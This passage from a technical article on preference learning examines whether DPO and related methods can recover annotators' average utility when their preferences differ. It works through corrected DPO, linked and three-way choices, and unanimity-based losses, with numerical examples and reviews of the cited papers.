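$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(\Delta')\big],$$

where $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ are the same annotator's utility differences in the two comparisons.

The trick is to query the trained network about the same comparison twice. Let $J_1$ be its output when both comparisons are A against B and the person picks A each time. Let $J_2$ be its output when the person picks A once and B once, in that order. Then

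$$J_1=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)^2],\qquad J_2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))],\qquad J_1+J_2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)].$$

The variance of the choice probability is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, or $J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2$. It is $0.350-0.546^2=0.051$ in Population 1 and 0.097 in Population 2.

This is a variance of probabilities, and the correction needs a variance of utilities. Near $\bar\Delta$, a small change in utility changes the choice probability by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)$ times as much, so the variance changes by the square of that slope. Dividing it out gives Lemma 5.3:

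$$V=\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

The formula still contains the unknown $\bar\Delta$. DPO already has an expression for it in terms of the policy being trained, the difference in log ratios

$$h=\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)},$$

which equals $\bar\Delta$ when $\pi$ is the target policy. Corrected DPO therefore predicts that a random annotator chooses A with probability

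$$P_\alpha(A\succ B)=\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

and fits the policy to the recorded choices by maximizing the total of $\log P_\alpha$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has $\alpha=0$, and the expansion calls for $\alpha=1$. Because $P_\alpha$ comes from an approximation, it can fall below zero, where the logarithm has no value. The loss replaces anything smaller than a tiny positive constant with that constant.

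### A test with simulated annotators

Shirali and colleagues tested the method in a small artificial world with 40 prompts and 40 possible responses, both numbered around a circle. There are three equally common types of annotator. The first type most prefers the response whose number matches the prompt's, the second prefers the response 10 places further on, and the third prefers the one 10 places back. Each type's utility falls linearly with distance from its favorite position until it reaches zero. The starting model gives every response the same probability, $\beta$ is 1, and all annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

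Average utility is highest near the two outer positions, 10 places on either side of the prompt, so the target policy favors those. DPO favored responses near the middle, as it favored the medium summary in the earlier example. Corrected DPO already favored the outer positions at $\alpha=1$. Increasing $\alpha$ strengthened this preference and brought the policy closer to the target.

That result is encouraging, but the setting suits the method. The simulated annotators make independent errors by construction, the data are plentiful, and the joint-likelihood model has to learn only a small set of questions. The paper's experiments with a language model tested a different loss, so they don't show how the correction behaves on real text.

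### The correction on the running example

Solving $P_\alpha=0.546$ for $h$ gives the score that corrected DPO would assign to A over B with unlimited data. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to these populations, which the paper does not discuss. The third column adds a population in which half the annotators prefer A by 1.799 and half prefer B by 1.184.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
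|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is A | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Two answers are both A | 35.0% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| DPO score for A over B | +0.19 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Corrected score, $\alpha=1$ | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| True average difference | +0.20 | −0.27 | +0.31 |

The correction is almost exactly right for Population 3. It slightly overshoots in Population 1, where plain DPO was closer. In Population 2 it moves the score from 0.19 to 0.31, away from the true value of −0.27. (For Populations 2 and 3 the equation also has solutions near +1.93 and −2.24, which fit the data equally well, but training that starts from the reference policy, where $h=0$, reaches +0.31 first.)

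Populations 2 and 3 give the same frequencies for single answers and for linked pairs, so no method that uses only those frequencies can determine which response has the higher average utility. The populations differ in skew. In Population 3, the two groups are equally large and equally far from the average. In Population 2, a minority is far from the average on one side, and the variance does not depend on which side that is.

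Part of the error comes from underestimating the variance. The minority in Population 2 sits on the flat part of the choice curve, so its strong preference barely spreads out the choice probabilities. Even with $\sigma'$ evaluated at the true average, Lemma 5.3 gives a variance of 1.61, while the true variance is 4.59. However, using the true variance would increase the error and put the score at +1.18. Adding more terms of the expansion would not fix the error either, because the Taylor series of $\sigma$ around −0.27 converges only for deviations smaller than about 3.15, and the minority's preference lies 3.62 below the average.

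A stronger correction can change the sign. Let $v$ be the variance of the choice probabilities, the top line of Lemma 5.3. For $h$ near zero,

$$P_\alpha\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{h}{4}\,(1-4\alpha v).$$

As long as $4\alpha v$ is below 1, a response that wins most of its comparisons with another gets a positive score against it. A probability can't have a variance above one quarter, so at $\alpha=1$ the correction cannot reverse a single comparison on its own. At $\alpha=3$, Population 1 would score +0.57 and Population 2 would score −0.65. Both scores have the correct sign but are too far from zero. Population 3 would also score −0.65, which is wrong. A developer cannot determine which $\alpha$ to use from the linked pairs.

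The same limit applies to the summary-length example, because a minority again holds the strong preference in each comparison with the medium summary. At $\alpha=1$ the corrected policy would give the medium summary 33.8 percent, slightly more than DPO's 33.6 and further from the target of 26.4. In the circular world the ranking did change at $\alpha=1$, probably because each response has to fit its comparisons with 39 others at once, and the correction enlarges some of those differences more than others.

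### What a third answer adds, and a fourth

A third answer from each annotator distinguishes Populations 2 and 3, which two answers could not. The probability that an annotator picks A three times in a row is 28.9 percent in Population 2 and 32.2 percent in Population 3.

In general, let $p$ be a random annotator's probability of choosing A. If answers are independent given the annotator, the probability that $j$ answers are all A is $\mathbb{E}[p^j]$, the $j$th moment of $p$. A developer with $k$ answers per annotator can estimate the first $k$ moments. If an annotator chose A in $X$ of $k$ answers, the share of that annotator's groups of $j$ answers that are all A is $\binom{X}{j}/\binom{k}{j}$, and averaging this over annotators gives an unbiased estimate of the $j$th moment. Tian and colleagues also point out that the data hold no information about the distribution of $p$ beyond these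 $k$ moments.

With a known number of types, a limited number of moments is enough. For two types, call their choice probabilities $p$ and $q$, and write $m_j$ for the $j$th moment. Both probabilities solve the quadratic equation $z^2=az-b$ with $a=p+q$ and $b=pq$. Multiplying this equation by powers of $z$ and averaging over the population gives

$$m_2=a\,m_1-b,\qquad m_3=a\,m_2-b\,m_1.$$

These are two linear equations in $a$ and $b$. The moments of Population 2 are 0.54621, 0.39560 and 0.28913, which give $a=0.751$ and $b=0.0147$, so the solutions of the quadratic are 0.731 and 0.020. The first moment then fixes the shares of the two types at 74 and 26 percent. Taking log-odds shows that the first type prefers A by 1 and the second prefers B by about 3.9, so the average preference for A is −0.27. If there really are two types, three linked answers per annotator are enough to identify these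 values, which no number of anonymous choices could do.

For $K$ types, the required number of answers per annotator is $2K-1$. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits the result for yes-or-no answers to work by Teicher in 1963. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved it for observations of any kind, without assumptions about how each type's observations are distributed. They also showed that the number can't be lowered in general, because for every $K$ some mixture of $K$ types is not identifiable from $2K-2$ observations per person. Populations 2 and 3 are an example for $K=2$. The data determine how large each type is and how it chooses, but not which type is which, and average utility doesn't depend on those labels.

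The theorem rules out only rival explanations with $K$ types or fewer. A population with more types can still produce the same frequencies, so the developer has to know an upper limit on the number of types. With five types, each person would have to answer the same question nine times.

Without such a limit, no fixed number of answers per annotator identifies average utility in every population. An annotator's utility difference is the log-odds of $p$, so the average difference is $\mathbb{E}[\log\frac{p}{1-p}]$. The first $k$ moments of $p$ determine the average of every polynomial in $p$ up to degree $k$, but the log-odds function is not a polynomial. So for any $k$, two populations can share the first $k$ moments and still differ in average utility. If the developer knows a bound on the size of every annotator's utility difference, polynomials can approximate the log-odds closely over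 the remaining range of $p$, and the uncertainty about average utility shrinks as $k$ grows.

Tian and colleagues studied how well moments recover the whole distribution of $p$. With enough people, the error of their method shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and they proved that no method can improve on that rate. Treating each person's share of A answers as that person's probability gives an error that shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{k}$. But the guarantee for their method also includes a sampling error that grows roughly like $3^k$ and falls only with the square root of the number of annotators, so the method needs many annotators when $k$ is large.

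Average utility is harder to estimate than the result may suggest, because log-odds change rapidly near probabilities of 0 and 1. If sampling error lowered the minority's estimated probability of choosing A from 2 percent to 1 percent, its estimated preference for B would rise from 3.9 to 4.6, which would shift the population average by 0.18.

### Independent answers are hard to get

The moment calculation treats a person's answers as independent flips of one coin, but a person who sees the same two responses again may remember the first answer and repeat it. In Gölz and colleagues' model of annotators, answers to a repeated question can be perfectly correlated. An annotator might, for example, form one noisy ranking of all the responses and answer every question from it. Each answer on its own still follows the Bradley–Terry model. But if everyone in the running example answered this way,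 both answers would be A 54.6 percent of the time in both populations. The calculated variance of choice probabilities would then be 0.248 in each, the largest value that the pooled share allows, and linking answers would give no information about which response each annotator prefers or how strongly.

Waiting longer between the two answers makes memory less of a problem, but the preference itself may change in the meantime. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic finding from political surveys that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question months apart. Some had no opinion and answered anyway. In linked data, such people look like annotators who are indifferent between A and B, and so do people who hold a strong view each time but change it in between.

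Habits can also link an annotator's answers. An annotator who tends to pick whichever response appears first will seem consistent when the order stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish this habit from a weak preference, such as preferring A in 75 percent of contexts because different considerations come to mind. They regard the weak preference as something a model can reasonably learn. In two feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was systematic, so it did not average out as independent errors would.

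Psychologists disagree about how often a person's repeated choices are not independent. Michael Birnbaum questioned the independence assumption in 2011 and 2012, in response to models that treat these choices as independent draws from a fixed distribution. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) replied in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates* that the false-positive rate of his tests was unknown and that the tests' results did not replicate within the same participants.

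The joint-likelihood model can be trained on an annotator's answers to different questions, so annotators do not have to answer the same question twice, and their memory of an earlier answer matters less. Suppose annotators compare a long and a short summary of one article, and later a long and a short summary of another. People who like length will tend to choose the long one both times. A network trained on many such pairs of answers can learn how agreement between answers changes as the questions become more alike. $J_1$ is its prediction for the limiting case in which the two questions are identical and the errors are still independent.

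That prediction is an extrapolation, and its accuracy depends on what the questions share. If people disagree about one prompt for reasons that affect no other prompt, such as their opinion of a particular local politician, their other answers don't reveal the disagreement and the network will underestimate the variance. Including literal repeats in the training data could make the network overestimate the variance, because it would learn the effect of people remembering their earlier answers along with their preferences. The network's outputs may also be inconsistent with each other. If $J_1$ is smaller than $(J_1+J_2)^2$, Lemma 5.3 gives a negative variance.

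Modeling how answers depend on a question's features can also reduce the number of answers needed from each person. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) studies populations in which each type's probability of answering yes depends on a weighted sum of a question's measured features, with different weights for each type. Under the paper's conditions, three answers per person to different questions identify the number of types, their shares and all their weights. Three answers are enough for any number of types, whereas repeating a single question would take $2K-1$ answers per person for $K$ types. But the developer has to know which features matter and trust that utility is linear in them. With many more answers from each person, a developer could skip the mixture model and estimate that person's utility function directly.

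## Asking for a choice among three responses

Linking answers requires each annotator to answer at least twice. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one answer per annotator is enough to identify how utility functions vary across the population if annotators choose among three responses, but not if they choose between two. The answers can stay anonymous, and the developer does not have to know how many annotator types exist, but does have to know which features of a response people care about.

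### The random-coefficients logit model

The result comes from economics, where researchers often see each buyer choose only once, among products with known features. Their standard tool for such data is the random-coefficients logit model. Applied to annotators, it assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features,

$$u(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists measurable features of the response, such as its relevance or style, and $\theta$ lists the weights that one annotator gives them. The features are the same for everyone, but the weights vary across the population with some unknown distribution $f$. When annotators choose among $n$ responses, the share who pick $y_1$ is

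$$\int \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y_1))}{\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y_i))}\,f(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

When choosing between two responses, each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model. Work on varied preferences often assumes that the features are known. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, makes this assumption to study how a system could infer a new person's weights from a few choices.

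Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairwise choices do not identify $f$. They use a population in which half the annotators have weights $\theta$ and the other half have weights $-\theta$. If an annotator in one half picks a response with probability $p$, an annotator in the other half picks it with probability $1-p$, so every comparison splits evenly, whatever $\theta$ is.

Suppose three responses have values of −2, 0 and 2 on a single feature. In an indifferent population, every annotator gives the feature a weight of 0. In a divided population, half the annotators have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of −1. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations. But when shown all three responses, an annotator with a weight of 1 chooses them with probabilities of 1.6, 11.7 and 86.7 percent, respectively, and an annotator with a weight of −1 has the same probabilities in reverse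 order.

| | Value −2 | Value 0 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent population | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Divided population | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |

Of 50 annotators who each answer once, about 17 would pick the middle response in the indifferent population and about 6 would in the divided one.

The middle response works because both kinds of annotator avoid it. If the three feature values are $-s$, 0 and $s$, an annotator with weight $\theta$ picks the middle response with probability

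$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta s}+e^{-\theta s}}\approx\frac13-\frac{\theta^2s^2}{9}$$

when $s$ is small. Changing the sign of $\theta$ makes no difference, so opposite annotators no longer cancel out. The pooled share gives the average of $\theta^2$, and the higher terms of the expansion give the averages of $\theta^4$, $\theta^6$ and so on.

### The conditions

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that such choices determine the whole distribution of weights, whatever its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem with four conditions:

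- Annotators choose among at least three responses. They only have to name their favorite, not rank the others.
- An annotator's weights are independent of the responses that the annotator sees. Random assignment achieves this. The condition can fail if annotators write their own prompts, because people who care most about politics may also ask about it most.
- The features of each response can take any value in some open set around zero. In practice, responses have to differ along every feature separately, and by arbitrarily small amounts. Fox and colleagues point out that the range of variation can be narrow, whereas related proofs relied on a feature that varies very widely.
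- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages of the powers of $\theta$ to determine its distribution. Formally, if $m_l$ is the average of $\lVert\theta\rVert^l$, every $m_l$ is finite and the sum of $m_l^{-1/l}$ over all $l$ is infinite (the Carleman condition). Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this, but the log-normal distribution, which has a heavier tail, does not.

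The model is a strong assumption because it implies that adding a third response never changes an annotator's odds of picking one of the original two over the other. If some annotators pick the middle response because it feels like a safe compromise, a developer who trusts the model will mistake them for indifferent annotators.

The distribution can also be hard to estimate even when it is identified in theory. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that, when weights vary continuously, the share of people whose weight lies below a given value is only "irregularly" identified. No well-behaved estimator of that share can therefore reach the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error.

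### Pairwise choices can already reveal the average

The indifferent and divided populations have different distributions of weights, but the average utility of every response is zero in both, so both have the starting model as their target policy. The counterexample shows that pairwise choices are not enough to determine how far annotators disagree, but it leaves open whether they are enough to determine the average utility. The extent of disagreement matters to Chidambaram and colleagues because they want to train a policy for each type of annotator and limit the regret of the worst-served type.

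In fact, under the same linear model, they reveal it. Chidambaram and colleagues do not make this argument, but it takes only a Taylor expansion. Let $\Delta$ again be the amount by which a random annotator prefers A to B. Now take two responses that differ in the same direction as A and B, but only by a fraction $t$ as much. Since utility is linear in the features, each annotator's preference between them is $t\Delta$. The share who pick the response on A's side is

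$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(t\Delta)]=\frac12+\frac{t}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]-\frac{t^3}{48}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^3]+\frac{t^5}{480}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^5]-\cdots$$

A developer who knows this share for all small $t$ can compute the average of every odd power of $\Delta$. The slope at $t=0$ is a quarter of the average utility difference whenever that average exists, even if the averages of higher powers do not. The even powers are missing because $\sigma(z)-\frac12$ changes sign when $z$ does. Two annotators with opposite weights cancel out in the choices, just as they do in the average utility difference.

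The formula assumes a temperature of 1. If everyone shares an unknown temperature, the slope gives average utility only up to a common scale factor, which affects the target policy in the same way as changing the penalty weight $\beta$. If some annotators choose more erratically than others, the slope underweights them.

In the running example, comparisons of A with B do not distinguish populations 1 and 2, but comparisons of responses that are more similar to each other than A and B are do distinguish them. The table gives the share of choices that go to the response on A's side.

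| Size of the difference, relative to A and B | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 1/2 | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| 1/4 | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| 1/10 | 50.5% | 49.4% |

When the responses are more alike, the minority in Population 2 moves off the flat part of the choice curve, so the strength of its preference has more effect on its choices. Multiplying the deviation from one half by $4/t$ estimates the average difference. When the differences between responses are one tenth of their original size, the estimates are +0.20 for Population 1 and −0.26 for Population 2, compared with true values of +0.20 and −0.27.

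The estimate needs many answers because the choices are so nearly even. With $n$ answers, the standard error of a share near one half is about $50/\sqrt n$ percentage points. Placing Population 2's share two standard errors below 50 percent takes about 6,300 answers when the difference is a quarter of the original, 24,000 when it is a tenth, and more than 2 million when it is a hundredth. Larger differences need fewer answers but can give the wrong sign, as A and B themselves do, and the developer does not know in advance how small the difference must be to avoid this. Even if the developer picks the best difference for each number of answers, halving the error of this simple estimate takes about eight times as many answers.

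### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

Proposition 5.1 of Shirali and colleagues shows that the ranking of responses by average utility cannot be learned from anonymous choices. It applies to a finite set of responses whose utilities can take any values, so comparing A with a near-copy of A gives no information about B. If utility is instead linear in a response's features, a response with features halfway between those of A and B must have a utility halfway between theirs for every annotator.

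This excludes one of the populations in their proofs, where every comparison splits evenly but one response has the highest average utility. If comparisons between similar responses split evenly in every direction, the slope is zero in every direction, so all responses have the same average utility.

Linear utility still allows the other construction, in which an ever smaller minority holds an ever stronger preference and everyone else is indifferent. Whatever the difference between the two responses, the share of people choosing either one can differ from one half by at most half the minority's share of the population. So under linear utility, unlimited pairwise choices identify average utility in each population, but no fixed number of choices is enough for all populations.

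A third response does not help with that. Raising A's utility by 1,000 for one annotator in 1,000 raises its average utility by 1, but changes how often any response is chosen by at most 0.1 percentage points, whether annotators choose among two responses or three.

In theory, the responses do not need to be nearly identical. Iaria and Wang show in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand* that the choice probabilities in this model are real analytic for any distribution of weights. The values of a real analytic function on one short interval determine it everywhere else, so exact shares for a range of larger differences would also determine the slope at zero. With real data, however, extrapolation would enormously magnify small errors in the shares.

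Comparisons between similar responses have practical problems too. If people cannot perceive a small difference, they will split evenly whatever the average is. A slight habit of picking the response shown first could outweigh a preference of half a percentage point, unless the developer randomizes the order. Developers also cannot simply add such pairs to ordinary training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that pairs labeled as ties made DPO worse at translation and summarization, although variants of DPO that assign a probability to ties did not have this problem.

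### Two annotator types

Three-way choices are not always necessary, even for learning the whole distribution, although the title of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper refers to their "necessity". In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied populations with exactly two types, without assuming anything about features. They proved that pooled pairwise choices among five or more responses determine both types' utilities and their population shares, except in a set of cases with measure zero. With three-way choices, four responses are enough.

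Counting equations makes these numbers plausible. With two types and five responses, there are nine unknowns (four utility differences for each type and one population share) and ten observed shares, one for each pair of responses. Four responses would leave seven unknowns but only six pairs. Three-way choices among four responses give eight independent shares for the same seven unknowns. Counting does not prove that the solution is unique, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check uniqueness for one set of values, which let them extend the result to almost all others. If the developer already knows the population shares and has both pairwise and three-way choices, even three responses are usually enough, according to *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020).

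One of the special cases is a population split equally between two types with exactly opposite utilities. A real population is unlikely to be exactly balanced, but a nearly balanced one may take a great many answers to resolve.

### An experiment with personality phrases

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on a population built around such a balance. They used 990 phrases from a personality questionnaire, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. "Act wild and crazy," for instance, scores +1 on extraversion. They then defined three artificial personalities by their weights on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism:

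- $P_1=(3,0,2,0,-2.5)$, for 30 percent of annotators
- $P_2=(-3,0,-2,0,2.5)$, the exact opposite of $P_1$, for another 30 percent
- $P_3=(0,2,0,2,0)$, for the remaining 40 percent.

The annotators were simulated. Each one saw either two or three phrases, once, and picked the one that best matched its personality, with Bradley–Terry noise. The researchers used these choices to train versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, with EM-DPO, an algorithm that sorts annotators into groups and trains one model per group. For each personality, they used the score of the model that suited it best. For comparison, they trained one model on all the data with ordinary DPO, and a separate model for each personality using its true label and plentiful data.

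| Accuracy | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices gave higher accuracy than pairwise choices for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but still about 18 points lower than training with true labels. For $P_3$, they were less accurate than either pairwise method, although the paper describes them as best on accuracy overall. Weighted by population share, average accuracy is 60.4 percent for EM-DPO with three phrases and 58.0 percent for both pairwise methods.

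These differences are small for the number of examples tested. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy rests on that many, its standard error is about 3 points, and even the 7-point gain for $P_1$ is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Some of the gain may also come simply from the extra information in each choice, since choosing among three phrases shows that the winner beat two others instead of one. A cruder method, which groups annotators by the wording of the phrases they chose, also improved by 0.7 to 1.6 points with three phrases. Training an ordinary DPO model on three-way choices would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment does not include one. The experiment also does not meet the theorem's condition on features, because trait scores of −1, 0 and +1 cannot vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

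Ordinary DPO's result for $P_3$ fits the argument about averages. Because the utilities of $P_1$ and $P_2$ cancel out, a phrase's average utility in this population is exactly 0.4 times its utility for $P_3$, so both utilities rank all phrases identically. Ordinary DPO came within 4.4 points of the model trained on $P_3$'s own labels, even though it was trained on anonymous pairwise choices.

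## Collecting a label from every type of annotator

Three-way choices and comparisons of similar responses recover average utility only if utility is linear in known features. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can drop that assumption by collecting much richer pairwise data. In their design, the developer knows the annotator types, all types are equally large, and one member of every type labels each comparison. These data identify the target policy, but the developer must train only on comparisons where all types agree.

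### Why unanimous answers identify the target

Let there be $K$ types, and let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which type $k$ prefers A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a member of type $k$ chooses A with probability $\sigma(\Delta_k)$ and B with probability $\sigma(-\Delta_k)$, and the ratio of the two is $e^{\Delta_k}$. If the members answer independently, the odds that they unanimously choose A over unanimously choosing B are

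$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\prod_k\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=\exp\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k\Big)=e^{K\bar\Delta},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average utility difference. Pooling averages the types' choice probabilities, which the flat parts of $\sigma$ distort. Unanimity multiplies their odds, and multiplying odds adds up the utility differences exactly.

Among unanimous comparisons, A therefore wins with probability $\sigma(K\bar\Delta)$. As in corrected DPO, let $h$ be $\beta$ times the difference between A's and B's values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which equals $\bar\Delta$ when $\pi$ is the target policy. Proposition 6.1 of the paper gives the loss for one comparison:

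$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(K h) & \text{if every type chose A,}\\ -\log\sigma(-K h) & \text{if every type chose B,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is ordinary DPO when there is only one type. With several types, the factor $K$ converts the sum of the utilities into their average. Without it, training would produce the optimal policy for a penalty weight of $\beta/K$, and that policy would move too far from the starting model.

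Suppose three equally large types, X, Y and Z, compare A with B:

| Type | Utility of A minus that of B | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Y | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Z | −2 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| All three together | | 7.7% | 2.8% |

The three types agree in 10.5 percent of comparisons. When they do, the odds in favor of A are $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1. Dividing the log-odds of 1 by the three types gives 0.33, the true average difference. The other 89.5 percent of comparisons also require three labels each but contribute nothing to this estimate.

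Shirali and colleagues tested this loss in the same circular world of 40 prompts that they had used to test corrected DPO. The trained policy came close to the target policy, and they attribute the remaining deviations to limited data and imperfect optimization.

Whenever X, Y and Z agree, at least one of them has chosen against their own preference, so the method relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry model describing such errors correctly. Suppose instead that one type prefers A by 6 and the other two each prefer B by 2, which gives A an average advantage of 0.67. Under the model, the first type chooses B 0.25 percent of the time. If all annotators also answer at random 4 percent of the time, that rate rises to 2.2 percent and the estimated advantage of A falls to 0.02, even with unlimited data.

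### Why training has to ignore disagreement

In the example, the most common result is that X and Y choose A while Z chooses B, which happens 57 percent of the time. A loss that counted this result in favor of A could make the policy worse, even though discarding it seems wasteful. If Z preferred B by 4 instead of 2, B would have the higher average utility, by 0.33, yet the same two-to-one vote for A would become more common, at 63 percent.

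Theorem 6.2 of Shirali and colleagues generalizes the point. With more than three types, any consistent loss of a certain form must discard every comparison with disagreement. The theorem's conditions are:

- Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the types are equally large.
- The loss is a sum with one term per comparison. Apart from the labels, each term depends only on the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to the two responses.
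- The loss has to be consistent whatever the types' utilities are.

The first step of the proof shows that each term can depend on the trained policy only through $h$. The total probability that the target policy gives to A and B depends on how good all the other responses are, so it can change while the utility difference between A and B stays the same.

The second step is easiest to see with two types, using a shorter argument than the paper's. Let $g_{AB}$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ when type 1 chooses A and type 2 chooses B, and define the other three derivatives in the same way. For a consistent loss, the expected derivative must be zero at $h=\bar\Delta$. Dividing by the probability that both types choose B turns this condition into

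$$g_{AA}\,e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}+g_{AB}\,e^{\Delta_1}+g_{BA}\,e^{\Delta_2}+g_{BB}=0.$$

Raising $\Delta_1$ by $t$ and lowering $\Delta_2$ by $t$ changes neither the average nor the outer terms. The four derivatives also stay the same, because they depend only on $h$. But the term with $g_{AB}$ grows by a factor of $e^t$, and the term with $g_{BA}$ shrinks by the same factor. The equation can hold for every $t$ only if $g_{AB}$ and $g_{BA}$ are both zero, so comparisons on which annotators disagree have no effect on training.

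With more types, the same shift between any two that disagree eliminates every mixed result, so the conclusion also holds for two and three types. Shirali and colleagues' proof requires at least four types because it uses extreme cases, in which some types are almost certain to choose one response.

Developers can still use the mixed results if they give up one of the conditions. Corrected DPO gives up consistency. Shirali and colleagues suggest an alternative that gives up training the policy without an explicit reward model. Developers instead fit a reward model for each type and average the scores. A model fitted to Z alone can distinguish the case where Z chooses B 88 percent of the time from the case where Z chooses B 98 percent of the time.

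When there are few types, the share of discarded comparisons overstates how much information is lost. Suppose new members of X, Y and Z label the same pair repeatedly. For the same precision, the unanimity loss needs about twice as many comparisons as estimating each type's log-odds separately and averaging them. The factor is only two because a unanimous result is informative about all three types at once. With many types, much more information is lost. If ten types are all nearly indifferent, they agree on 0.2 percent of comparisons, and the unanimity loss needs about 51 times as many comparisons as separate estimates.

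In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) use mixed answers without knowing any annotator's type. They ask the same annotator to compare the same pair $d$ times. If the annotator chooses A in $W$ of those comparisons, one of their methods estimates the utility difference as $H_W-H_{d-W}$, where $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$. With four comparisons, the estimate is 0.83 for an annotator who chooses A three times and 2.08 for one who always chooses A. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of the first $d$ terms of an infinite series for the true difference. If utilities are bounded, the error from omitting the remaining terms shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

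The number of repeats only needs to grow with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the method must detect. Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this rate. Even so, in Population 2 of the running example, this estimator needs 12 answers per annotator before it correctly favors B. The method also assumes that an annotator's repeated answers are independent. It is designed to rank AI models by average utility, not to train one.

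### An experiment with Llama 3

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity loss on the language model Llama-3-8B. They replaced the labels on pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with choices by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Utility depended only on the combined length of prompt and response, so they knew the true average utility of every response.

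Length is a realistic source of disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair, and found conflicting preferences in 39 percent of pairs in one and 24 percent in the other. In a sample of these conflicts that they analyzed by hand, verbosity was a factor in 38 and 44 percent, while errors in the responses were a factor in only 14 and 24 percent. Most of the comparisons that a unanimity rule would discard therefore seem to reflect taste rather than carelessness.

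For the ordinary methods, each of the 160,800 training pairs got a label from one randomly chosen type. For the unanimity loss, the researchers sampled a choice from each of the three types and resampled until all three agreed. They then measured how often the trained model ranked two test responses in the same order as true average utility. The table gives the mean of five training runs, with the range in parentheses.

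| | One random type per pair | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% (85.4–92.3) | 93.9% (92.0–95.3) |
| DPO | 67.4% (65.6–68.8) | 71.7% (66.6–75.2) |

Both gains are 4.3 points, and accuracy improved in all five runs for each method. The gains in individual DPO runs ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points. The choice between a reward model and DPO mattered far more than the extra information. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked responses much better than DPO did with unanimous labels.

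The comparison does not use equal numbers of labels, because redrawing until the types agree discards many of them. If the type that likes long texts chooses the longer one at least half the time, and the type that likes short texts chooses the shorter one at least half the time, all three types can agree in at most half of the draws. Each pair then needs at least two rounds on average, or six labels, so the unanimous dataset takes at least 965,000 simulated labels to build. Pairs about which all types are nearly indifferent take 12 labels on average, and a pair like the one that X, Y and Z compared takes 29.

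These additional labels also make the final labels more accurate. For X, Y and Z, a unanimous label favors the better response 73 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a label from a randomly chosen type. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less noisy labels rather than from aiming at the right target.

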